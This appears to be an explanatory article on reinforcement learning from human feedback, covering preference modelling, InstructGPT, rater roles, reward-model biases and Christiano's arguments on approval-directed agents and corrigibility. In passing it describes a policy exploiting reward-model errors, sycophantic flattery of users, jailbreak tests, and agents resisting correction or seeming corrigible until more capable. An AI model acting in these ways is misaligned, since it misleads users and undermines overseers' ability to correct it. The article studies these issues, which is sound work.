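# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and learned deference: what training on human preferences teaches models to treat as authoritative

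## How human judgments become a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. People compare two outputs and record which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and developers then adjust the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and video games and later applied it to language models. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022.

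A language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn a base model into an assistant. Lambert divides it into supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model imitates example answers; preference optimisation, where it learns from comparisons between answers; and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

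RLHF is a form of preference optimisation that is distinguished by taking its corrections from people. An answer counts as better because somebody preferred it, whereas in a mathematics exercise a program can compare the model's result with a known solution. What a model learns from human corrections, especially about the people who make them, is disputed, and much of the dispute depends on details of the method.

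### Goals that people recognise but cannot write down

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error against a numerical reward. It works well when somebody can write the reward down, as with the score in a video game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) starts from tasks where nobody can, such as getting a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer could try a rough formula based on the robot's sensors, but the robot will often score well on it without doing what anyone wanted. Demonstrating the task doesn't help either if the robot has many joints and a body unlike ours, though people can still tell a good attempt from a bad one.

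A learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to score all of it would be too expensive. Christiano and colleagues therefore used a small number of human judgments to train a reward model, which then scored everything else. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy (the system in training) acted in its environment and learned to increase its predicted reward. A person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of that behaviour and chose the better one, declared a tie, or passed. The reward model was repeatedly refitted to the choices made so far.

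Most raters were contractors who read a one- or two-sentence task description and took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 human comparisons, the policy performed nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. The researchers also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula, using 900 comparisons in under an hour.

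The Atari results were uneven, and they could be checked against each game's true score. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback beat training on the game's own score, because raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, which gave the policy something to learn from before it had managed to pass one. In Qbert, the policy never got beyond the first level, perhaps because raters found short clips of the game hard to follow.

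The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, the policy later behaved in ways that the comparisons didn't cover. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless identical rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training corrected this.

### From choices to scores

A choice between two clips, or two answers, is not yet a number. To get one, Christiano and colleagues used a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

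P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference. Equal scores give 50%. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 differ by 1 and imply that raters prefer the first answer 73% of the time; a gap of 2 implies 88%. The gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in much the same way.

Developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model gave answer A a 73% chance of being preferred, a label for A adds 0.31 to the loss and a label for B adds 1.31, so unexpected labels change the scores more. If raters keep splitting 73 to 27 in favour of A, A's fitted score ends up 1 point above B's. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers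 at random, since people slip at a fairly constant rate even when the right choice is obvious.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics of the method, that comparisons can reveal only differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a question would leave the predictions unchanged. A high score therefore means only that an answer is better than the alternatives. Lambert notes that raters often choose between answers that are all wrong, so the answer with the highest score may be wrong too.

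The fit also cannot distinguish a mild preference that everybody shares from a strong one that a minority rejects, because both can produce the same 73%. Nor do the labels record why a rater chose an answer. One rater may choose it because it is correct, another because it is well laid out, and a third because it agrees with something the user said.

### From scores to behaviour

With a reward model in hand, developers turn to the language model itself, which now plays the part of the policy. They could simply train it to score as high as possible. But the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those that raters compared, and a policy that strays far from them can find high scores that no rater would endorse. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

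average reward − (1/β) × drift

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers that the policy gives. It is zero when nothing has changed. β is the optimisation strength, so a larger β weakens the penalty on drift and pushes the policy harder towards high reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write the objective this way in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Many other papers, including two discussed below, multiply the penalty by β instead, so a larger β means a gentler push.

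The objective has an exact solution. For each question, the best possible policy satisfies

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

where the sign ∝ means that one then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The proof is short. Call the distribution on the right, after rescaling, the target. A little algebra turns the objective into a constant minus 1/β times the divergence between the policy and the target. A divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the policy does best by matching the target.

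Suppose the starting model gives one answer 90% of the time and a rival answer 10% of the time, and the rival's reward is one point higher. Training raises the rival to 23% with β at 1, 69% with β at 3, and 94% with β at 5. In each case, training adds β times the reward gap to the rival's log-odds, the logarithm of its probability divided by the other answer's. A stronger initial preference therefore takes a larger reward gap or a larger β to overturn.

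In this idealised form, the method only reweights answers that the starting model could already give, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. It can also turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the model. If 55% of raters favour one style of answer, the Bradley–Terry gap is 0.2. With β at 10, a model that used both styles equally before training will then use the favoured one 88% of the time. Real training only approximates this result. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), updates the policy in small steps and may stop well short of the ideal.

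Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to reach the same target without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, calculates the reward from the policy. The ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one determines the reward that would have produced it, up to a constant that cancels when answers are compared. Developers can therefore put these ratios into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the preference labels. The ideal policy has the same mathematical form as before and magnifies small leans in the same way.

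### InstructGPT

The version of RLHF that later systems copied came from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 base models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters to follow instructions. OpenAI used a screening test to pick about 40 contractors, who supplied the human judgments. The researchers called the resulting models InstructGPT.

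The contractors first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on a set of 12,725 prompts, most of which the contractors had also written. Then, for each of 33,207 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so there were far more comparisons than prompts. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict these rankings. In the last stage, the policy answered 31,144 prompts from OpenAI's customers, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO updated the policy, with a penalty for drifting from the imitation-trained model.

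That last set of prompts came with no human labels. During the reinforcement learning stage, no person judged the individual answers the policy was learning from, and the contractors' judgments reached it through the reward model's estimates. For the largest model, this stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3.

Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

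The contractors who compared the models had also supplied the preferences used to train InstructGPT, which could have biased the comparison in its favor. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with a separate group of contractors who had produced no training data and had not gone through the screening, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Reward models also generalized fairly well, predicting the choices of contractors in their own training group 72.4% of the time and those of contractors outside it 69.6%. InstructGPT had evidently learned more than the quirks of particular raters. But both groups came from the same two hiring platforms, so the check provides little evidence about the preferences of people in general.

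The evidence that the models became more truthful is less clear-cut. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though elsewhere they call the improvement small but significant. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain nothing beyond the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. Preference and truthfulness mostly rose together, but the smallest InstructGPT was an exception. Contractors preferred its answers to those of the largest GPT-3, yet it did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of its own size.

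The instructions to the contractors may explain part of that. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when labelling the training data, but reversed the order for the final evaluations.

Other habits of InstructGPT suggest how closely a policy can follow the instructions given to its raters. The model often hedged when a plain answer would do, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had asked contractors to reward epistemic humility. It also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories before adding that no hard evidence supported them. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of prompts with false premises in the training data. No experiment supports either explanation, but both attribute the model's behavior to OpenAI's choices about the data.

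### The place of human labels in 2026

Developers have since replaced or supplemented most parts of that pipeline. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a single sequence of imitation, reward modelling and reinforcement learning in 2022, and reports that open recipes had added automatically checked tasks by 2024. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek centred the training of its reasoning model R1 on large-scale reinforcement learning with such tasks. Several leading developers now train many specialist models and merge their skills into one.

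Developers therefore train models on other signals as well as human preference labels. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes two whose use has grown quickly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is used mainly for mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer, for instance against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. An AI judge applies the criteria one at a time and combines the results into a score.

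AI feedback can also replace the human rater, with a language model choosing the better of two answers. In the best-known form, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model chooses using a written list of principles. People write the principles but don't need to compare the answers. Much of the appeal is the lower price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent.

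Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and that no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The best available estimate is Lambert's informed guess in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a recorded conversation. He says that developers now use little human-written demonstration data, that some human preference data probably remains, and that synthetic data likely has a much bigger role. He also says that reward models are still used but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Lambert helped build open models at the Allen Institute for AI and reads the published recipes closely, but his estimate does not draw on the closed laboratories' records.

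Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, most of them synthetic, while InstructGPT had used fewer than 13,000 prompts. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes using another language model as the reward model to score answers. This reward model was trained on two collections of human preferences and a synthetic set on safety, and was rewarded for matching the recorded rankings and helpfulness scores. One of the two collections comes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of different models.

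*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same preference data. When its developers ran RLHF both with and without the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model became so much worse at following instructions that they could not fully recover the gains from an earlier stage of automatically checked tasks. They settled on running RLHF with reasoning only. Human labels may be a small part of the data, but a preference stage late in training can still undo gains from earlier stages.

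One reason to keep paying for human labels is that, by Lambert's rule of thumb, they are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but repeat the same biases throughout the data. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias that every label shares. Human raters can share a bias too, as the later evidence on flattery shows.

### Whose authority?

Saying that a model "learns to respect human judgment" doesn't specify whose judgment. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this when they listed the groups whose preferences had shaped InstructGPT, including the contractors, the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and the customers who sent the prompts. When asking whose judgment a model defers to, it helps to distinguish four candidates.

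The rater compares answers for pay and is usually no longer involved by the time anyone uses the model. The developer decides what raters should look for, which principles an AI judge applies and how strongly to optimise for the scores. The user talks to the model and in most cases never scored any answers, although visitors to Arena vote on answers to their own questions. The scoring process is a reward model, a rubric or an automatic test, and its output is the only signal in the reinforcement learning stage of which answers the policy should favour.

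Suppose a user insists on a wrong date for a treaty. Deferring to the user means accepting the date, but the developer's instructions may call for a polite correction. A rater who looks up the date will prefer the correction, while a rater in a hurry may prefer the answer that sounds agreeable. The scoring process will reward answers that resemble the ones raters tended to choose. On an easy question, where following the user, the developer, the raters or the scoring process would lead to the same answer, the model's behaviour does not show which of them it has learned to follow.

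There are three main views of what this training teaches models. The first is that models learn to defer to people, giving a person's judgment weight because of who the person is, beyond any evidence it supplies. If so, a user's insistence alone should sway the model, even when it has good evidence that the user is wrong. The second is that models learn a reliability prior, an expectation of how often each kind of source is right. A date for a treaty should then carry more weight from a historian than from a stranger, and little from anyone with a record of mistakes. The third is that models learn only to satisfy whatever scores them. Their apparent respect for people would then last only as long as the scoring process rewarded it, and changing the scorer should be enough to change the behaviour.

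## Whose judgment the preference labels represent

A preference label records what a rater chose. The rater may be applying someone else's rules, like a clerk who rejects an expense claim, or deciding the matter themselves, like a juror who votes to acquit. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely say what role their raters have, and that this role should determine how they collect the labels.

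### Three roles for a rater

Coyne calls the raters' possible roles extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under evidence, raters help the designers learn either a fact or what a community thinks. Under authority, raters decide as representatives of the public, and their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it is mistaken.

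Suppose a model has written a plan for a seven-day fast, and raters must judge whether it is harmful. Under extension, they guess whether the company would call the plan harmful, so the company's staff can change any label that doesn't match their own view. Under evidence, a doctor who rates the plan may know of risks that the staff have overlooked, so the staff would need some reason to think the doctor wrong before changing the label. Members of the public may know nothing about fasting, but their labels can still be good evidence of what people consider harmful. Under authority, a panel decides whether the system should hand out such plans, and the staff can't discard its decision just because they would have chosen differently.

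Coyne draws out what each role implies for four decisions, applied here to the fasting plan.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who tend to judge as the designers do | Does this plan break company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own labels | Majority vote; dissent is probably error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge, such as doctors | Given what you know, could this plan hurt someone? | See whether raters agree | Majority vote is usually enough |
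| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people consider this plan harmful? | Agreement is no test of quality | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to give this plan? | Agreement is no test of quality | Whatever is fair; majority vote is the usual starting point |

Developers commonly measure label quality by how much raters agree, but this is often the wrong measure when the question is about values rather than facts. If doctors disagree about whether a fast is dangerous, some of them are mistaken. But perhaps no one is mistaken when citizens disagree about what a chatbot should be able to say, so a developer who discards the dissenters' labels excludes the views of part of the public.

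Being hired to compare answers does not give raters authority over the company that hired them. For raters to have that authority, Coyne also requires that they be a random or representative selection of the population and that the designers consent to be bound by them. Few pipelines come close to meeting either condition.

### The roles in real pipelines

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, and OpenAI's account supports that classification. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their preferences as researchers. They wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They also selected contractors partly for agreeing with them. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement.

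The pipeline also relied partly on the contractors' own judgment. Ouyang and colleagues asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech for, which makes more sense if the researchers wanted knowledge they lacked. The instructions for the final evaluations prioritized truthfulness as a matter of company policy, but for borderline cases they suggested that contractors ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which depends on personal preference. Coyne suspects that mixed or vague instructions like these help explain why raters so often disagree, but offers no measurements.

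Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary demographic survey. Three quarters of them were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Their demographics hardly matter if the contractors' job was to reproduce the researchers' judgments, but would matter a great deal if anyone presented the contractors as representatives of the public.

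Anthropic took a different approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), mostly letting crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The researchers looked at the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those who wrote sophisticated and varied conversations. They did not filter workers by agreement, and later found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

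Coyne reads this as a way of gathering evidence, noting that Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". Coyne seems right about the intention, but the labels were weak evidence about facts. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Writing well also does little to qualify someone to judge harm. Bai and colleagues guessed that good writers would be good judges, and chose spot-checks of writing partly because they were easy.

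Coyne also criticises Anthropic for discussing hard cases with its workers on Slack, which would have diluted their independent judgment. But Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and hear about problems. The criticism applies better to OpenAI's chat room, where researchers answered questions about labelling.

Coyne's main example for authority comes from outside RLHF. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a classifier for toxic online comments that predicts how each annotator in its training data would label a new comment. The person deploying it specifies the make-up of a jury, for instance six men and six women divided evenly among four racial groups. The system fills the seats with matching annotators, predicts their labels and combines them, then repeats this with many juries of the same make-up.

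Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries of raters with 2.9 times the share of non-White members in a large toxicity dataset, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. These juries changed 14% of the classifications, so the choice of raters can matter a good deal even when the comments and the labels stay the same.

It is less clear whether these jurors have authority. The practitioner picks the jury and doesn't have to make it representative, which fails one of Coyne's conditions. Gordon and colleagues suggest giving women and Black jurors a central place because they are common targets of online harassment. One could defend that as fair, but one could equally argue that targets of harassment are better at recognising it, in which case the jurors are supplying evidence rather than exercising authority.

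### What averaging does to disagreement

Raters in the best-documented projects agree with each other about three quarters of the time. Ouyang and colleagues screened the contractors who produced their training data for agreement with the researchers, and report that these contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The rate was 77.3% in a separate group that was not screened, so the screening evidently did not produce a group whose members agreed more with each other.

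In an earlier OpenAI paper on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. So at least some disagreement about summaries comes from oversights or different readings of the task, which discussion can fix. Taking the most common label from three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

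Disagreement about toxicity or harassment may not go away so easily, and a developer can't tell from an agreement rate whether raters are making mistakes or consistently prefer different answers. Two raters will agree 73% of the time if each independently picks the better answer 84% of the time. They will agree equally often if 84% of people always favour one kind of answer and the remaining 16% always favour the other kind. A majority vote corrects mistakes in the first case but overrides a consistent minority in the second.

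To tell these apart, a developer needs several labels for each comparison and a record of who gave them. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, to save money. They acknowledged that the average preference may be the wrong target, and that a minority group's preferences should perhaps count for more when a text mainly affects that group.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how such disagreement affects a reward model. They use the term hidden context for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. They proved that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often, on average, it beats the others, regardless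 of how much was at stake in each comparison.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of raters are in this position and lose one point of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain twenty points. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving it out therefore scores 1.39 points higher than mentioning it. With β at 3, a model that mentioned the grant half the time before training would mention it about 1.5% of the time if training reached its optimum.

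Better fitting can't solve this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ordering by average benefit from comparisons alone. They do not treat this as purely a defect, since a system that counted intensity would give extra weight to whoever held the most extreme preferences. Another problem, shared with voting, is that raters can sometimes get more of what they want by misreporting their preferences.

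### Can designers and the public share control?

Coyne thinks some roles can be combined. A jury's verdict, for example, may carry weight both because juries tend to get the facts right and because of how the court selected them. But he calls combining extension with authority "flatly inconsistent". Representatives of the public have authority only if they are independent of the designers, and raters lose that independence when designers select them for agreement, train them on worked examples and overrule their mistakes.

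This argument is convincing for a single label. If the company will change the verdict on the fasting plan whenever it disagrees, the panel has decided nothing. A developer could also engage in what Coyne calls responsibility laundering, by advertising its raters as independent while keeping control of the results and letting some of the blame for bad outputs fall on the raters.

It is less convincing as a rule about whole pipelines, as Coyne's reply to one objection shows. The objection is that raters can't have authority over designers who set up the process and to whom they answer. Coyne replies that organisations can delegate authority, as governments do when they create independent agencies. Designers may choose which values raters judge and how their answers are combined, provided that they don't interfere afterwards. On this account, designers use their own judgment to set the question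 that the public answers, much as a judge instructs jurors on the law without choosing their verdict.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that chooses a target population, collects principles from it, and uses them to train and evaluate a language model. Coyne says that the AI applying the principles extends the public's judgment, not the developer's. The people with the authority to make a judgment can therefore make it at one stage of the pipeline and an AI can extend it at another, provided the AI is faithful to those people.

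OpenAI has combined public input with its own control more loosely. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it intends, found that the two largely agreed, and adopted changes based on the disagreements. This is coherent, but unless OpenAI had committed in advance to accept the results, the respondents influenced its decisions only by supplying evidence about public opinion and had no authority over them.

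Coyne's claim therefore still holds as a point about who makes the final decision on a given question. He proposes giving different questions to different pipelines. Designers could settle matters of style, knowledgeable raters could check medication doses, and a representative panel could decide whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy. Somebody must still decide how much each pipeline counts when their answers conflict. He suggests asking again whether designers, evidence or public authority should settle that, but this only repeats the same problem at a higher level.

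### Values that come from the base model

Even if a developer got all of this right, the labels would not fully determine the reward model. Developers usually make a reward model by adapting an existing language model, and the reward model keeps some of the original model's tendencies.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading public reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as a possible answer to 54 variations on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked about the worst thing instead. They then looked at where the models ranked words from a psychological word list that concern individual achievement, called agency words (such as "success"), and words that concern relationships, called communion words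 (such as "love").

Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring answers included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models. One developer had used the same preference data on both base models, and the top answers were variations of "Love" for Gemma and "Freedom" for Llama.

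To isolate the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, then stabilised without closing. Runs on a second dataset, with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, suggested that roughly 100,000 pairs are needed to mitigate the difference. Even that many did not close the gap between either of these models and one built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A Llama and Gemma pair that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs still differed strikingly, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities.

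Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the purely pretrained versions of both small models gave to these words. The split is therefore probably not just a trace of earlier raters left by the instruction tuning that both models had already been through. Most of their evidence concerns one-word answers, and scoring a page of advice about fasting is a quite different task. Still, two developers could hire the same raters, give them the same instructions and end up with reward models that favour different values.

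Comparisons with surveys also suggest that reward models share leanings that nobody chose. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score the possible answers to 493 questions from US opinion polls, turned the scores into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The overall closeness of the match depended mostly on the model, but the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order (average rank correlation 0.67). They best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Elle found no evidence that prompting could steer the models away from their biases. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the preference labels from that of the base models, so it can't show how much each contributes to these leanings.

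Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, studied a reward model trained partly on Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In 26% of these pairs, the model gave the higher score to the answer that the human had rejected. This result looks more dramatic but is probably less informative, because the model still agreed with the labels 74% of the time, about as often as raters agree with each other. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to ambiguous entries in the data.

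### Raters' beliefs about the model

A rater's choice can also depend on what the rater thinks the model can do. Someone choosing between a fast route along a cliff and a slow route inland may prefer the fast one for an expert driver and the slow one for a beginner. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car.

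They randomly assigned participants to watch an introductory video of the car driving safely, one of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or none. Everyone then compared the same kinds of clips, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, both legally. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks. The researchers analysed 46 in each group, using only answers given with extremely high confidence.

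People who had seen the bad driving favoured caution more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the bad driving was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The experiment therefore supports the claim that opposite first impressions lead to different preferences, but it provides little evidence of how far either impression moves raters from their usual preferences.

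Such beliefs can also affect the policy. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent on a small grid with cliffs, using labels from an artificial rater who assumed that the agent would move randomly at some rate. When the agent made no random moves, labels from a rater who assumed none produced an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 when the rater assumed random moves half the time. When the agent did move randomly half the time, the correct assumption produced −7.36, compared with −8.45 for assuming no random moves. But when the agent moved randomly 10% of the time, it did better if the rater assumed no random moves than if the rater assumed the correct rate.

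These experiments involved driving and grids, and raters may think differently about text. But a similar ambiguity could easily arise with a chatbot. A rater who prefers a hedged answer about fasting may think the topic calls for caution, or may doubt that the model knows much about medicine.

### What the reward model never receives

Siththaranjan and colleagues show what can happen when preference data omits the reason for a label. Anthropic had collected its helpfulness and harmlessness labels separately, under different instructions. The researchers trained reward models on each set and on both together, with nothing in the combined data to show which instruction a rater had followed. They then tested the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the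 time, compared with 52.4% for the model trained on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for the one trained on both. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at predicting which ordinary answers people found helpful.

Their remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Answers on which the raters' standards conflict tend to get a wide range, and a cautious developer can penalise them. In the more successful version, this penalty cut the preference for harmful answers to 13.4%. A wide range can show that labels conflict, but not whose standard any one label reflects.

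Standard preference labels also leave out the rater's role. If a contractor following company policy, a doctor and a citizens' panel all mark the fasting plan as the more harmful of two answers, their judgments produce identical records, each containing a prompt, two answers and a winner. A developer could add the rater's role to the reward model's input, but the standard method doesn't. If a model learns to treat some people's judgment as authoritative, it has to learn this from patterns in the prompts and winning answers, such as how often the winning answer agreed with the user or cited an expert.

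## The view that preference training teaches deference to people

In early RLHF, people made all the preference labels, and answers that pleased people earned the reward. The labels didn't specify whose judgment a model should respect, but on one view, a model trained this way learns to give weight to people's wishes and opinions in their own right. Starting from much the same account of the training, hopeful researchers expect a system that accepts correction, while critics expect an assistant that tells people what they want to hear.

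### Choosing what the overseer would approve of

The hopeful version of this view predates RLHF. In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Paul Christiano, later the lead author of the robotics and Atari study, describes an artificial agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything because Arthur predicts his ratings.

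When Arthur plays chess, it looks for moves that Hugh would think good rather than moves that win, so Hugh's judgment limits how well Arthur plays. Christiano thinks developers can raise that limit. Arthur could predict how Hugh would rate its choices if he had hours to think, powerful computers and many assistants. It could also predict his ratings of each small decision in its search instead of the final move.

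In return, mistakes should do less damage. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would do sloppy work and somebody would soon notice. But an agent with slightly wrong goals of its own would have a reason to hide the problem.

Poorly chosen ratings can still encourage dangerous risks. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and assumes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh should mark down behaviour for being risky, or make the ratings reflect how bad a collapse would be. Preference labels can go wrong in the same way, since they record only which option was better. If raters who know the state of the bridge prefer crossing 99 times out of 100, the Bradley–Terry formula puts crossing 4.6 points ahead.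 A policy could follow those labels and take a risk that the same raters would have forbidden in advance.

### The basin of corrigibility

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word more broadly, for a system that helps people find out whether they built it properly, fix their mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control. An agent that acts on a person's preferences stops when that person presses the off switch simply because the person prefers that it stop.

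This reverses the familiar worry that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist changes to that goal. Overseers have preferences about whether the agent protects its goals, and an agent guided by those preferences would comply with them. It wouldn't need to understand the overseer in detail. In *Act based agents*, Christiano points out that even the vaguest understanding of humans is enough to guess that a user would not approve of being killed.

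Christiano further argues that a roughly corrigible agent will help to make itself more corrigible. Suppose an assistant with a partly mistaken picture of its developer's preferences helps to design its successor. An agent with its own goal would tend to pass that goal on, errors included. A corrigible agent would try to give the successor the developer's preferences, because even a poor picture of the developer should include the developer's wish for a more accurate one. Many slightly wrong starting points would then lead towards the same acceptable result, and Christiano calls this range of starting points a basin of attraction. He compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm.

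The argument requires an agent that cares about what its overseer wants now, including the overseer's wish to correct it. An agent might instead share its overseer's long-term values and accept correction only as a means of furthering them. Christiano thinks this would be fragile, since a slight divergence in values would turn the two into adversaries.

Christiano calls the argument informal and grants that some small changes to an agent's design would move it out of the basin. He also concedes that learned corrigibility is only as reliable as the learning, and looks to adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which the system fails and training on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the concept of corrigibility to AI research, worries that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways once it reconsiders the same principle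 with greater intelligence. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons, so it would not be a separate principle for the agent to reconsider.

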